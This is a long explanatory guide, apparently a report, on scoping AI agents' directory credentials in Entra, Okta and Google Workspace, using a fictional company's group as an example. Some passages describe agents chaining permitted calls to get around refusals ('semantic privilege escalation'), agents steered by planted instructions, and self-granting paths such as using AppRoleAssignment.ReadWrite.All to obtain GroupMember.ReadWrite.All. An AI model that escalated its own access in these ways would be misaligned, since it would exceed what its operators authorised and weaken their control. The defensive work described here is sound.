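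Counting operations is also crude because it gives correcting a phone number the same weight as assigning an administrator role. The measure of administrative functions is meant to catch the most dangerous operations, but it gives only a yes or no, based on words in the operation's name or address. If both grants include administrative operations, it cannot show which grant is worse.

The tables also leave out object scope. They show that a permission lets an agent change a group's members, but not whether it applies to Finance-Reports alone or to all 800 groups, so a credential for one group can have the same footprint as one for the whole directory. Xu argues that including such details could only produce more incomparable grants. For the invented company, the number of groups a credential covers may matter more than anything in the table above, so the approver has to compare it separately.

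The narrowest permission for a job can also change as vendors add new ones, so a grant that was minimal when an administrator approved it may not be minimal a year later. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes AppRegistration.Create, new in August 2026, as a way to avoid giving applications Application.ReadWrite.All just so that they can create registrations. Microsoft's documentation already listed the new permission, but the author could not yet assign it in their own organisation. The article also describes two new permissions for user accounts, one that allows creating them and one that allows updating them but not creating or deleting them. It recommends that someone in each organisation keep track of such additions.

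### Asking for permissions one step at a time

A company can also let the agent request more permissions as it needs them, instead of choosing them all in advance. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools, describes how this works. If the agent's token does not cover a request, the server refuses it and lists the missing permissions. The agent's software then asks for a new token with both these and the permissions it requested before, and tries again.

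An agent can end up with more access than it needs even if it makes the narrowest choice at each step. In the toy table, suppose the agent first has to see which applications a group opens. It takes AppAssigner, which allows the fewest operations. It then has to read the member count, so it adds GroupReader. It now holds {1, 2, 4, 5}, which includes the power to assign applications. Someone considering both steps together would have chosen DirectoryReader, which allows only {1, 2, 4}.

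Xu tested how often this happens on 23,448 generated sequences of two to eight operations, each within a single Google service. A program that took the narrowest grant at every step got the smallest grant for the whole sequence in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Even when it took the widest minimal grant at every step, it got too much access in only 5.5% of cases.

In Google's services, requesting permissions step by step does little harm in itself. The test did not cover Microsoft Graph because its published file lacks the necessary information. Incomparable grants are about ten times as common in Graph, so the result for Google's services may be too optimistic for an agent that works in Entra.

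### How six models chose

An agent that asks for its own permissions has to decide which of several sufficient grants to request. Xu tested six leading language models from six vendors on this choice. For each of 285 Graph tasks, the models saw a shuffled list of minimal grants and sufficient but larger ones, and Xu told them to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. The models made 1,708 decisions in total.

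| What the model chose | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| A minimal sufficient grant | 99.0% |
| The grant with the fewest operations | 74.1% |
| A grant that was smallest, or tied for smallest, on all four risk measures | 66.7% |
| A grant that another option matched or beat on every measure | 22.1% |

The models almost never requested permissions that were plainly too broad. They would score nearly full marks on benchmarks of over-privileged behaviour, because those benchmarks are usually designed as if each task had only one smallest set of permissions that would suffice.

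The 66.7% is not quite a success rate, because some lists may have contained no grant that was smallest on all four measures. But in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so no preference among the four risks would explain the choice.

In a separate experiment, the models chose only among minimal grants. When they saw just the names of the permissions, they picked the grant that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu also showed them how many operations each grant allowed, this rose to 79.9%, so some of the poor choices came from missing information. With the operation counts, three of the models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so 53.1% to 76.5% of the time.

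The models also sometimes changed their answers. Xu asked some of the questions five times, using a setting that allows more varied answers, and a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases.

In all of these experiments, the agent chose from a fixed list of grants that would work. A deployed agent has to write its own request, and it can also ask for too little or for a permission that doesn't exist, so the experiments don't show how often agents request too much in practice. They suggest that a company shouldn't accept an agent's proposed permission just because no subset of it would do the job.

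### What real applications ask for

Xu's tables show what applications could request, while *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examines what real Microsoft 365 applications do request. The researchers found more than 8,000 applications, but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Many stores don't show permissions before installation, so the researchers set up a test organisation and had a program install applications automatically to see what they requested, which worked for 432.

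The 1,069 applications requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. The researchers sorted the applications into 24 groups by purpose, such as file management or booking desks, and compared each with others in its group to judge whether its request was unusual. Three statistical methods all flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%.

An unusual request may still be justified. Brochesia, which helps on-site workers solve technical problems through Teams, was among the 139 because all eight of its permissions were limited to the team where someone installs it. Limiting permissions this way is good practice, but so few applications do it that Brochesia looked suspicious. Excessive requests, meanwhile, don't stand out when most applications of the same kind ask for too much.

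The researchers examined eight of the flagged applications by hand and concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their case descriptions clearly support this for only four. One of the four, a sales add-on called Seismic for Outlook, requested app-only Directory.Read.All, which lets an application read the whole directory. Another, Vacation Tracker, could change every user's calendar.

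Google's marketplace seems to have a similar problem. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications for Google Workspace and found that most asked for broad rights to read and change data but needed only a small part of it. Both studies relied on published descriptions to determine what the applications needed and did not observe them running, so they may have missed legitimate uses. They also covered applications in general, not AI agents specifically. Still, the findings make it likely that many excessive grants come from applications requesting more than they need, and that choosing between incomparable grants is a second, subtler problem.

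### What the approver should write down

Xu recommends showing all the minimal grants to the person who approves the request, because choosing between them means deciding which risk matters more. In practice, the approver or whoever prepares the request can do this in five steps:

1. List the operations that the task needs, leaving out any that might be useful later.
2. For each operation, look up every permission that allows it, and combine these into grants that cover the whole task.
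3. Cross out any grant whose footprint contains the footprint of another one on the list.
4. Compare the remaining grants on the four measures and on object scope, and cross out any that is no better than another on all of them and worse on at least one.
5. If more than one grant is left, choose one and write down which risk decided it.

For a small task, the vendor's documentation is enough for the second step. For an application that is already running, a community tool called LeastPrivilegedMSGraph can work out a set of permissions from the calls the application has made. It uses a set cover algorithm, which looks for a small set of permissions that covers every call. The approver should still look for alternatives, since the fewest permissions do not always give the smallest footprint, and past calls may include some the application never needed to make.

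In the toy example, the company's note might read: "The agent needs to see which applications Finance-Reports gives access to. DirectoryReader and AppAssigner would both work. We chose DirectoryReader because we would rather let the agent read all 800 member lists than risk it giving all 5,000 users access to an application." If the company later decides that leaked membership lists are the greater danger, whoever reviews the credential will know which decision to reconsider.

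## Confining the credential to particular groups and applications

The fictional company now wants its agent to add and remove members of Finance-Reports as well as count them. In Entra, the agent adds a member by sending the request below, with the group in the URL and the new member in the body.

```
POST /groups/{id}/members/$ref
```

The smallest permission that Microsoft lists for this request is GroupMember.ReadWrite.All, plus Device.ReadWrite.All if the new member is a device. GroupMember.ReadWrite.All allows roughly the right operations, but on far too many groups. According to SpecterOps, a program that holds it can add members to every security group except those that can be assigned administrator roles. The invented company has no such groups, so the agent could change the membership of all 800 of its groups, including All-Staff.

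Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission lets a company restrict an app to certain SharePoint sites. Practical 365's *Apply the Principle of Least Privilege to Groups Administration* regrets that Entra has nothing like it for groups. ChrisStylianou (2023), in *Provided "OwnedBy" permissions for Groups and GroupMember*, asked Microsoft for permissions that would cover only the groups a program owns. The request was still open in March 2026, when another user commented that their security team could hardly approve any automation that needed the existing permissions.

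Entra has other ways to give a program rights over a single group. They don't use Graph permissions, which may be why people overlook them.

### Making the agent an owner of the group

An Entra group can have owners, who manage its membership, and an owner can be a program. For example, if an administrator makes the agent's service principal an owner of the Finance-Reports group, the agent can add and remove members there without any Graph permission. An answer on Microsoft's question forum, *Limit permissions to update a single Azure AD group via API*, adds that the program gets a 403 error when it tries to do this in a group it doesn't own.

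At least one software vendor relies on this. ZIRO offers it to customers who think GroupMember.ReadWrite.All is too broad for its product.

The documentation is thin, though. Carl_Karawani (2025) noticed that the calls worked and asked, in *Granting App ability to change group memberships by making it an owner?*, whether Microsoft supported them. The only reply came from someone who couldn't recall seeing the arrangement documented and suggested using it as long as it worked. Microsoft's general overview of Graph permissions does list owning a resource as one way for an app to get rights over it, so the behaviour is probably deliberate, but a company that depends on it should test it now and then.

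ChrisStylianou found that a program that owned a group could read the group's details but could not list its members, or list the groups it owned. An agent with only ownership could therefore remove a named person from Finance-Reports without being able to see who else was in it. Adding GroupMember.Read.All fixes that, but also lets the agent read the members of all 800 groups. The invented company's agent already has that permission for its counting job, so ownership would add only rights over Finance-Reports.

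Ownership also gives the agent more permissions than the task needs, because owners can add and remove other owners. If someone tricked the agent into making them an owner, they would still control Finance-Reports after the company withdrew the agent's rights.

### Giving the agent a role on an administrative unit

An administrative unit is a container for chosen users, groups or devices. When an administrator assigns a role on a unit, the role applies only to what the unit contains. For Finance-Reports, the set-up has two steps:

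1. A Privileged Role Administrator creates a unit and puts Finance-Reports in it, and no other group. They have to do this by hand, because a rule can fill a unit with users or devices but not with groups.
2. On the unit's own "Roles and administrators" page, they pick a role, such as Groups Administrator, and add the agent's service principal. Applications don't appear in the list until they type part of a name into the search box.

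A script can do the second step through Graph by setting the `directoryScopeId` field to `/administrativeUnits/{id}`. A single slash in that field means the whole directory, so the script's author should double-check the value. The company also needs a paid Entra ID P1 or P2 licence for each administrator of a unit.

The Practical 365 article describes a test of an app that had the Groups Administrator role on one administrative unit and no Graph permissions. The app updated a group inside the unit but failed to update one outside it.

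The Groups Administrator role is still broad, because its holder can delete groups in the administrative unit as well as edit them. The role doesn't allow the agent to create groups. If the company adds the Group.Create permission so that it can, the agent still can't manage a new group until somebody adds that group to the unit.

The unit also limits only which group the agent can change, not which users it can add. A reader of the article found they could add users from outside the unit to a group inside it and thought this was a bug, but the author replied that it was expected. The invented company's agent could therefore add any of the 4,960 other users to Finance-Reports, and so could an agent that owns the group.

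### A custom role with fewer rights

To avoid the power to delete, the company can build a custom role and assign that on the unit instead. Microsoft offers separate role permissions for different kinds of group. If Finance-Reports is a security group whose members administrators add by hand, two are enough:

- `microsoft.directory/groups/members/read`, to read the members;
- `microsoft.directory/groups.security.assignedMembership/members/update`, to change them.

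These permissions have names similar to Graph permissions, but they take effect only where an administrator assigns the role. Unlike the second, the first applies to groups that can carry administrator roles, which is a good reason to avoid assigning the role across the whole directory by mistake.

An administrator may be able to assign the role directly on a single group, without an administrative unit. Microsoft lists a single group among the objects on which an administrator can assign a role, but its reference for creating role assignments gives address formats only for the whole directory, a unit and an application. The unit is the safer choice because practitioners have published tests of it.

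### What the agent can read through a unit

Microsoft says that a service principal can't use a role on an administrative unit unless it also has permission to read the objects concerned. Service principals don't get that permission by default, and Microsoft says an administrator can't limit it to a unit. It advises giving the service principal the Directory Readers role for the whole organisation. An agent meant to work on only one group could then read basic information about the whole directory.

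Tests by practitioners contradict Microsoft's account. In the Practical 365 test, the app had no reader role, yet it could read any group in the directory if the request contained the group's identifier. Only the request for a list of all groups failed. This is worse than what Microsoft describes because the app could read groups outside its unit, but better because it worked without a role over the whole directory.

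*Scoping an App Registration to Administrative Units for Graph API* describes a second practitioner's test. With the Groups Administrator role on a unit, the app could see the properties and members of every group it looked up, including those outside the unit. With a custom role on the unit, it could read only the group in the unit and list that group's members. This result contradicts Microsoft's statement that an administrator can't assign such a limited read permission.

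The members came back as identifiers without names. To get the names, the author had to create a second custom role for reading users and a second unit to hold the users, because a unit whose users are added by a rule can't also hold a group.

One person ran both tests in one organisation. The second test initially used the wrong set of rights, because an earlier role stayed in force until the author had removed it from the app several times. Still, in both tests the app needed no reader role for the whole directory. The company should begin with the custom role alone and try the agent's actual requests. If one fails, it can then decide whether granting Directory Readers is acceptable.

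### Protecting other groups from the agent

A company can also protect the groups that the agent must not change. In Entra, it can put them in a restricted management administrative unit. Administrators without a role on that unit can't change the owners or members of the groups in it, even if they are Groups Administrators for the whole directory.

A restricted unit could help if the agent needs a broad permission for another job. The company might put All-Staff and the payroll group in the unit and leave the other groups as they are. It should use the agent's own credential to check that the block also applies to programs with Graph permissions. It has to choose the restricted type when it creates the unit, because nobody can change that setting later.

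Microsoft says that an owner can't manage a group in a restricted unit just by owning it. If another team moves Finance-Reports into a restricted unit, an agent that relied on ownership will lose the ability to manage that group.

### Confining the agent to one application

Suppose the company wants the agent to assign people or groups directly to the one application that Finance-Reports gives access to. The Graph permission AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All would allow this, but Dawson, in *Adventures in Least Privilege*, rejected it for a similar job because it lets a program grant itself further privileges, and there is no version limited to the applications a program owns.

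A custom role does the job with much less. Microsoft describes the set-up:

1. A Privileged Role Administrator creates a custom role with the permission `microsoft.directory/servicePrincipals/appRoleAssignedTo/update`.
2. They open the application in Entra, go to its own "Roles and administrators" page and assign the role there.

The holder can then manage only that application's assignments. If someone assigns the role from the organisation's general page instead, it covers every application. Microsoft's instructions show a person receiving the role, but a service principal can hold Entra roles too.

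Confining the credential to one application stops the agent from changing other applications, but doesn't limit how many people it can let into that one. The agent could still assign the All-Staff group to the application.

Ownership is the other way to confine the credential, but Dawson's article shows how it can go wrong. An Entra application has two records: the app registration, which defines it, and the service principal, which represents it in a particular organisation. Dawson's deployment program had created the registration and so owned it, but it could not assign groups to the application because Entra had created the service principal automatically, without making the program its owner. Having the program create the service principal explicitly solved the problem, because it then owned both records.

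Dawson's program also held Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, the permission limited to a program's own applications, so the article doesn't show that ownership alone would be enough. An owner can also manage much more than who may use an application. The custom role is better for an agent that only handles assignments.

### How one broad permission cancels the confinement

An agent can hold rights from several sources, such as Graph permissions, roles and ownership. With app-only access, these rights add up, just as the permissions within one grant do.

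A custom role scoped to the administrative unit lets the agent change the members of one group. If the agent also has GroupMember.ReadWrite.All, it can change the members of 800 groups, so limiting the role to the unit doesn't restrict it.

Practical 365 warns against giving an app Group.ReadWrite.All, because the app could then manage every group regardless of the limits on its role. In the first attempt described in *Scoping an App Registration to Administrative Units for Graph API*, the administrative unit contained one user, but the app could see everyone in the organisation because it also had User.Read.All.

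A developer can easily give an agent access to groups outside its administrative unit by mistake. The agent gets an "insufficient privileges" error when it requests a list of groups. The developer looks up the request in Microsoft's documentation, finds a permission ending in "All", and adds it, which makes the error go away. The unit and the role still look correct because nobody has changed them.

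Checking the Finance-Reports group won't reveal the problem either because, as SpecterOps notes, the pages showing which roles affect a group don't list programs that can change it through a Graph permission. The reviewer has to start from the agent and list all the access it has been given.

Combining rights isn't always harmful. An agent that owns Finance-Reports and also holds GroupMember.Read.All can read 800 member lists but change only the Finance-Reports list, which may be a reasonable tradeoff.

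### Okta: custom roles and resource sets

Okta makes this kind of confinement easier, because its roles have a place for it. As Okta's *Custom admin roles* explains, an assignment consists of an admin, a role and a resource set. The admin can be an app, the role is a set of permissions, and the resource set is a collection of resources to which the role applies. To set this up for Finance-Reports, an administrator would

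1. create a custom role with the rights to read the group and manage its membership;
2. create a resource set that contains only Finance-Reports;
3. bind the two together, with the agent's app as the member.

The same arrangement works for applications. Okta's *Create a resource set* describes adding individual groups and applications by name. There are also options to include all groups or all applications, which the administrator should not select here. According to Okta's *Role permissions*, "Manage applications" lets its holder create, edit and delete applications. The separate permission to edit an application's user assignments suits this agent better, although it depends on further permissions that Okta lists with it.

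Resource sets work only with custom roles, according to Okta's *Work with the resource set component*. A company can have 10,000 sets with up to 1,000 resources each, so several agents don't need to share one large set.

If the agent's role includes permissions for managing users, putting a group in the resource set lets the agent use those permissions on the group's members. For example, if the role could edit user accounts and the set included Finance-Reports, the agent could edit the accounts of that group's 40 members. The administrator should leave such permissions out of the role.

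Okta doesn't allow a principal with a custom role to give or remove the super admin role, even if the custom role's permissions for groups and users would otherwise allow it.

Okta also combines the rights of every role an account holds. Zluri's *Using a Custom Admin Role*, a set-up guide for a product that connects to Okta, warns about giving a custom role to an account that is already a Super Admin or Org Admin, because the token made from that account carries the broader rights. The company should use a new app for the agent and give it only the custom role.

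### Google Workspace: a role for groups, but no choice of groups

Programs used to need domain-wide delegation to manage groups in Google Workspace. This setting lets a service account act as users of the organisation, and the program would use it to impersonate an administrator. Google (2020) called this cumbersome and said it could give the service account too many privileges and make the audit logs hard to interpret. Since August 2020, administrators have been able to assign a groups role directly to the service account.

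This is an improvement because the agent no longer acts under an administrator's identity. But Google's announcement doesn't describe a way to limit the role to chosen groups, so the invented company should assume that an agent that can change members can do so in all 800. A custom role with fewer actions reduces what the agent can do to each group, but it still applies to all of them.

An agent that can edit every group can also edit Google's access groups, and so control who gets the services those groups turn on. To limit an agent to managing only the Finance-Reports group, the company would have to put its own program between the agent and Google.

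### Entra's agent identities

All the Entra methods above assume that the agent uses an ordinary app registration. In 2026, Microsoft made agent identities, its special principals for AI agents, generally available. The restrictions on these identities rule out most of the ways to confine an agent to one group.

A company creates agent identities from a blueprint, a template with their common settings. Adding the blueprint to a directory creates a record called the blueprint principal, and many agent identities can belong to it. An agent may also have a user account for services that accept only users.

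An agent identity has no secret or certificate of its own, and Semperis reports that Entra rejects attempts to add one. The blueprint authenticates with its own credential and gets an exchange token for a particular agent identity. The agent identity presents this token and receives the access token it uses for Graph.

Compass Security points out that anyone who steals a blueprint's credential can act as any agent created from it. If the company creates the Finance-Reports agent and a travel-booking agent from one blueprint, giving them different permissions protects against mistakes by either agent but not against a stolen credential. Agents that need to stay separate even if a credential is stolen should have separate blueprints.

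An agent can also inherit a permission from its blueprint if the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. The `allAllowed` setting makes every permission of a service inheritable, but agents still receive only those granted to the blueprint principal, including any granted later.

Suppose the blueprint has this setting for Microsoft Graph, and somebody grants the blueprint principal Group.Read.All because the travel agent needs it. The Finance-Reports agent also gets the permission, including the access it gives to files and conversations. This is hard to spot because, as Compass found, inherited permissions don't appear directly on the agent identity. Semperis could see them through the beta version of Graph but not through v1.0. A reviewer therefore has to check the agent identity, the blueprint and the blueprint principal.

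### What Microsoft blocks for agent identities

Microsoft explains the restrictions by saying that many powerful rights in Entra assume a human administrator with careful intent. For agent identities, it blocks a list of Graph permissions that even an administrator can't approve. Microsoft includes these among them:

- GroupMember.ReadWrite.All and Group.ReadWrite.All, for changing groups;
- AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, for assigning applications;
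- Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, despite its narrower reach.

GroupMember.Read.All is not on the list, so an agent identity can still do the original job of counting members.

The list has some odd gaps. For example, it includes Files.Read.All but not Group.Read.All, which also gives access to files. In a test published in June 2026, Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many permissions do little harm and don't need blocking, but Compass concluded that some of the allowed ones are powerful, and that a few can have effects similar to those of blocked ones.

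Compass spent about two weeks on the research and expects some of the behaviour to change. Microsoft also says that its lists will change. A block suggests that a permission is dangerous, but approvers shouldn't assume that unblocked permissions are safe.

Microsoft also limits an agent identity to built-in roles from a published list and doesn't allow custom roles. The identity can't join a group that has an administrator role, so it can't gain a forbidden role through group membership.

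### Which methods an agent identity can still use

The ban on custom roles rules out the two narrowest methods, a custom role on a unit and one on a single application. Groups Administrator isn't on the list of allowed roles, and Compass confirmed that it couldn't assign the role.

Other built-in roles hardly help. Microsoft lists 14 that an administrator can assign on a unit, but agent identities can hold only six of them. Two of the six, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, can manage Microsoft 365 groups but not security groups. If Finance-Reports were a Microsoft 365 group, either role assigned on a unit might work, probably with Directory Readers as well. According to Compass Security, one of the roles allowed for agents can manage security groups, but it can't be assigned on a unit, so the agent could again change the 800 groups.

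Microsoft suggests using Graph permissions when no suitable role exists. This does not work for changing group membership, because Microsoft blocks the Graph permissions that would allow it.

The remaining option is ownership, and an agent identity can probably own an ordinary group such as Finance-Reports. Microsoft's technical description of an agent identity includes a list of owned objects, and the only ban on group ownership that Compass reports is for groups that can carry administrator roles. It is unclear whether an agent identity could change the members of a group it owns, because the published tests of ownership used ordinary service principals. The company can test this in a few minutes with an empty group.

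Microsoft says that administrators can't add agent identities to administrative units. This restriction concerns who may manage the agent and doesn't affect which groups the agent may manage.

### The options for Finance-Reports

If the invented company uses Entra, it has to choose between an ordinary app registration and an agent identity. An app registration lets it confine the agent to one group, but an administrator could later add GroupMember.ReadWrite.All to that registration by mistake. An agent identity prevents that mistake but offers no well-tested way to change one group.

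For an agent that must change group members now, the best choice is the custom role on a unit, with regular checks that nobody has added a broader permission. If company policy requires an agent identity, it makes sense to try ownership first. If that fails, the agent can keep its read permission while a separate program makes the changes.

The table assumes that Finance-Reports is a security group and that the agent acts in its own name.

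| Option | Groups whose members the agent can change | What the agent can read | Open to an Entra agent identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra: GroupMember.ReadWrite.All | All 800 | Member lists of all 800 groups | No |
| Entra: owner of Finance-Reports | Finance-Reports | The group's details, but not its members | Probably, but untested |
| Entra: owner, plus GroupMember.Read.All | Finance-Reports | Member lists of all 800 groups | Probably, but untested |
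| Entra: Groups Administrator on a unit | Finance-Reports, which it can also delete | Any group whose identifier it knows, in tests | No |
| Entra: custom role on a unit | Finance-Reports | Finance-Reports and its members, in one test | No |
| Entra: custom role on the one application | None, but it can assign anyone to the application | The application's assignments, if the role includes reading them | No |
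| Okta: custom role with a resource set | Finance-Reports | Finance-Reports and its members | Does not apply |
| Google: groups role for a service account | All 800 | All 800 groups and their members | Does not apply |

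## Working out everything a credential can reach

Xu describes a grant's footprint, the operations its holder can call directly, as the "blast radius" of holding it. The footprint underestimates what the holder can reach whenever one of those operations creates a new right. Suppose the invented company gives its agent AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All so that it can assign people to applications. The footprint doesn't include changing the members of any group, but the agent can use this permission to grant itself GroupMember.ReadWrite.All and then change the members of all 800 groups.

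*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of calls that each pass the permission check but together do more than anyone meant to allow. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to do this. It may only be looking for a way around a refusal. It requires no software fault, and a system that checks one call at a time can't detect it.

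An approver also needs to know the credential's reachable set, which is everything it can be used to read or change through any sequence of calls, including calls that first grant the credential more rights.

### Drawing the directory as a graph

A reviewer can find everything a credential can reach by drawing the directory as a graph, with points (nodes) for principals, groups, roles and applications, joined by arrows (edges). An edge from A to B means that A can control B or gives access to it. BloodHound, a program from SpecterOps, maps Entra and Okta this way, and its documentation lists the permissions that create each kind of edge.

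If the agent owns the Finance-Reports group, the graph has an edge from the agent to the group, because an owner can change the group's members. A second edge runs from the group to the one application it gives access to. Together, the edges show that the agent can decide who uses that application, even though nobody gave it any rights over the application itself.

The result depends on drawing a few things correctly:

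- Belonging to a group is not the same as controlling it. The 40 members of Finance-Reports have an edge to the application but none to the group.
- An application needs two nodes, one for the use of it and one for its own identity in the directory. An employee who can open the expenses program doesn't gain that program's permissions, but someone who controls its identity does.
- Nested groups get no edge to an application assigned to the group that contains them, because only direct members receive it.
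- If a rule fills a group according to people's departments, anyone who can edit departments has an edge to the group.

### The search

With the graph drawn, the search takes four steps:

1. Start a set R with the credential and the permissions, roles and ownerships attached to it.
2. Look for an edge that starts in R and ends outside it. If the edge has conditions, check that R also contains everything they require.
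3. Add the node at the end of the edge to R, and note which edge led there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such edge is left.

R is then the reachable set. In symbols, it is the smallest set that contains the starting items and obeys this rule for every edge from u to v with conditions C:

if u ∈ R and C ⊆ R, then v ∈ R.

The conditions matter because some calls need two permissions. According to Microsoft's *Add members*, GroupMember.ReadWrite.All is enough to add a user to a group, but adding a service principal also requires Application.ReadWrite.All. An agent with only the group permission shouldn't be able to add its own service principal to a group, though it can add any of the 5,000 users. For this reason, *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traces an action back to all the conditions it depends on instead of following a single path.

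The edges noted in step 3 show how the credential reaches each node, so the reviewer can see which right to remove. The company's graph has about 6,000 nodes and, at ten groups per user, 50,000 memberships. A laptop can search the whole graph in seconds.

For delegated access, the reviewer has to run the search for each kind of person who might sign in and follow only the edges that both the person's rights and the agent's permissions allow.

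### Three credentials for the invented company

Suppose the company's 800 groups together give their members access to 90 applications, and another 30 applications are open only to people an administrator assigns individually. An application counts as reached if the agent can decide who may use it.

With app-only GroupMember.Read.All, the agent can read 800 member lists but can't change anything, so the search for things it can control finds nothing beyond the starting point.

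If the agent owns Finance-Reports and has no Graph permissions, the search goes from the agent to the group, and from the group to its application. It stops there because using that application gives the agent no further rights in the directory.

With app-only GroupMember.ReadWrite.All, the first round adds all 800 groups, and the second adds the 90 applications that those groups give access to. The credential can't reach the other 30 applications, because no group gives access to them and this permission doesn't cover assigning applications.

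| Credential | Groups it can change | Applications it can let people into | Member lists it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMember.Read.All, app-only | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Owner of Finance-Reports | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GroupMember.ReadWrite.All, app-only | 800 | 90 | 800 |

The second row has a zero because ownership alone doesn't let a program list a group's members. An agent that also kept GroupMember.Read.All would have the access shown in both of the first two rows.

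What a credential can reach may change even when nobody has changed the credential. If an administrator assigns the payroll application to the Finance-Reports group next month, the agent that owns the group will be able to let people into payroll. The reviewer should therefore repeat the search whenever a group gains an application or the agent gains a permission.

### The rights that enlarge the set most

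The right to change a group's members includes the power to give people whatever access the group provides. A mailing list may provide none, but the groups across the whole directory provide access to 90 applications. The agent can let people into all 90 without having access to any of them itself.

The right to add owners is harder to judge from a count. SpecterOps lists Group.ReadWrite.All and Directory.ReadWrite.All, but not GroupMember.ReadWrite.All, as permissions that let a program add owners to ordinary security groups. For the invented company, moving from GroupMember.ReadWrite.All to Group.ReadWrite.All would leave the first two numbers in the table at 800 and 90, but any owners the agent appointed would keep their control after the agent lost the permission. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) models the changing privileges of programs as a graph and rates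 the cases with irreversible steps as the most dangerous. Administrators can remove unwanted owners, but they have to notice them first.

A credential that can add owners to applications may be able to reach much more, because an application's owner can manage its sign-in credentials and so use its permissions. Application.ReadWrite.All allows a program to add owners to any application in the organisation. ServicePrincipalEndpoint.ReadWrite.All allows the same for service principals, though this isn't obvious from its name. A program with either permission can reach whatever the most powerful of the company's 120 applications can reach.

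Granting permissions to applications has no such limit. Microsoft's *Grant an appRoleAssignment for a service principal* describes one operation that assigns a role in one application to a user, a group or another program. When the recipient is a program, Microsoft calls the role an application permission. The same type of call can therefore let an accountant into the expenses program or give a program control over every group. This makes AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All dangerous, even though it sounds right for an agent that handles access requests. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on these roles cautions that the permission can raise the privileges of any app, user or group in the organisation.

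Permission to assign administrator roles has the same effect. SpecterOps reports that this permission, RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, also lets a program grant permissions to applications, and it treats both permissions as leading to control of the whole organisation. At the invented company, either one puts all 5,000 accounts, 800 groups and 120 applications within reach.

Ranking permissions by reachable set can give quite a different order from ranking them by footprint. Directory.ReadWrite.All opens 355 endpoints in app-only access by Xu's count, and it has a reputation for being dangerous. SpecterOps' *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think* (2024) attributes most of that reputation to misleading or incorrect documentation, and argues that people who worry about this permission may overlook more powerful ones. Under BloodHound's edges, its holder can change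 the members and owners of ordinary groups but can't grant permissions to applications. By those edges alone, it reaches the same 800 groups and 90 applications as GroupMember.ReadWrite.All. SpecterOps still advises caution, because the permission can reach more in some configurations.

### Role-assignable groups as a barrier

None of the company's 800 groups has an administrator role. Suppose it creates another group, Helpdesk-Admins, with a role that lets its six members reset other employees' passwords. In the graph, the group leads to the role, the role leads to thousands of accounts, and each account leads to everything its user can do. If the agent with GroupMember.ReadWrite.All could change this group, its reach would go far beyond 90 applications.

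Entra blocks that path, because it allows roles only on groups that an administrator marked for them at creation, called role-assignable groups. SpecterOps documents the effect on BloodHound's edges as follows:

| Permission held by a program | Can add members to ordinary security groups | Can add members to role-assignable groups |
|---|---|---|
| GroupMember.ReadWrite.All | Yes | No |
| Group.ReadWrite.All | Yes | No |
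| Directory.ReadWrite.All | Yes | No |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | Yes | Yes |

The agent's reach therefore stays at 800 groups and 90 applications, although the directory now has 801 groups. There is a small disagreement about the last row, because Microsoft writes that a program must "also" have RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory to add members to a role-assignable group, which suggests that it needs the ordinary permission too. The difference hardly matters, since a program with RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory could grant itself the ordinary permission.

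An agent that can't edit a role-assignable group directly could still gain access indirectly, so Microsoft also blocks several indirect methods. Nobody can nest another group inside a role-assignable group or use a rule to add members based on their attributes. Resetting a member's or owner's password requires at least the Privileged Authentication Administrator role, which prevents ordinary helpdesk staff from taking over a more powerful colleague's account.

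An administrator can still appoint owners for a role-assignable group, and those owners can manage its members, so the graph needs an edge from each owner to the group.

Group membership can also lead to a role through Privileged Identity Management, an Entra service that gives people roles or memberships for a limited time on request. The ban on nesting covers only active membership. According to Microsoft, an ordinary group can be an "eligible" member of a role-assignable group, and each person in the ordinary group can then activate their own membership. Suppose one of the company's 800 groups, Helpdesk-Trainees, is an eligible member of Helpdesk-Admins. An agent that can add people to Helpdesk-Trainees then has a path to the administrator role. Microsoft recommends requiring approval before people activate memberships of this kind. In the graph, the approval is a condition on the edge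 that the agent can't meet without a person's help.

The barrier also protects only groups that administrators have made role-assignable. The group that grants access to the payroll application is probably an ordinary one, even if the company cares much more about controlling payroll than a minor directory role. The company can protect such a group with a restricted management administrative unit instead.

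### What reading gives away

The barrier doesn't apply to reading. In Microsoft's custom roles, the permission to read all of a group's properties also covers role-assignable groups, so a credential that can't change anything may still list the six members of Helpdesk-Admins. With that list, someone planning to steal a password knows which six of the 5,000 accounts are most worth attacking.

Membership lists also supply part of the graph, and Directory.Read.All gives access to much of the rest. An agent with that permission, or an outsider who steers the agent with planted instructions, could run the reviewer's search and find the shortest path to an administrator role. The company should guard its own copy of the graph for the same reason.

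It helps to mark read edges differently and not follow them further, because knowing who belongs to a group doesn't give the agent any rights. The exception is a secret that the agent can read. If an agent with Group.Read.All can open a group conversation that contains an administrator's password, the read edge leads to everything that administrator can do. No directory records where such passwords are, so the reviewer can only treat broad access to files and messages as a possible path.

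### The limit that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no single program can work out, for every system of rights, whether a given right can spread.

They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed list of commands changes the table. A command can check that certain rights are present, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. In one of their examples, a command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it.

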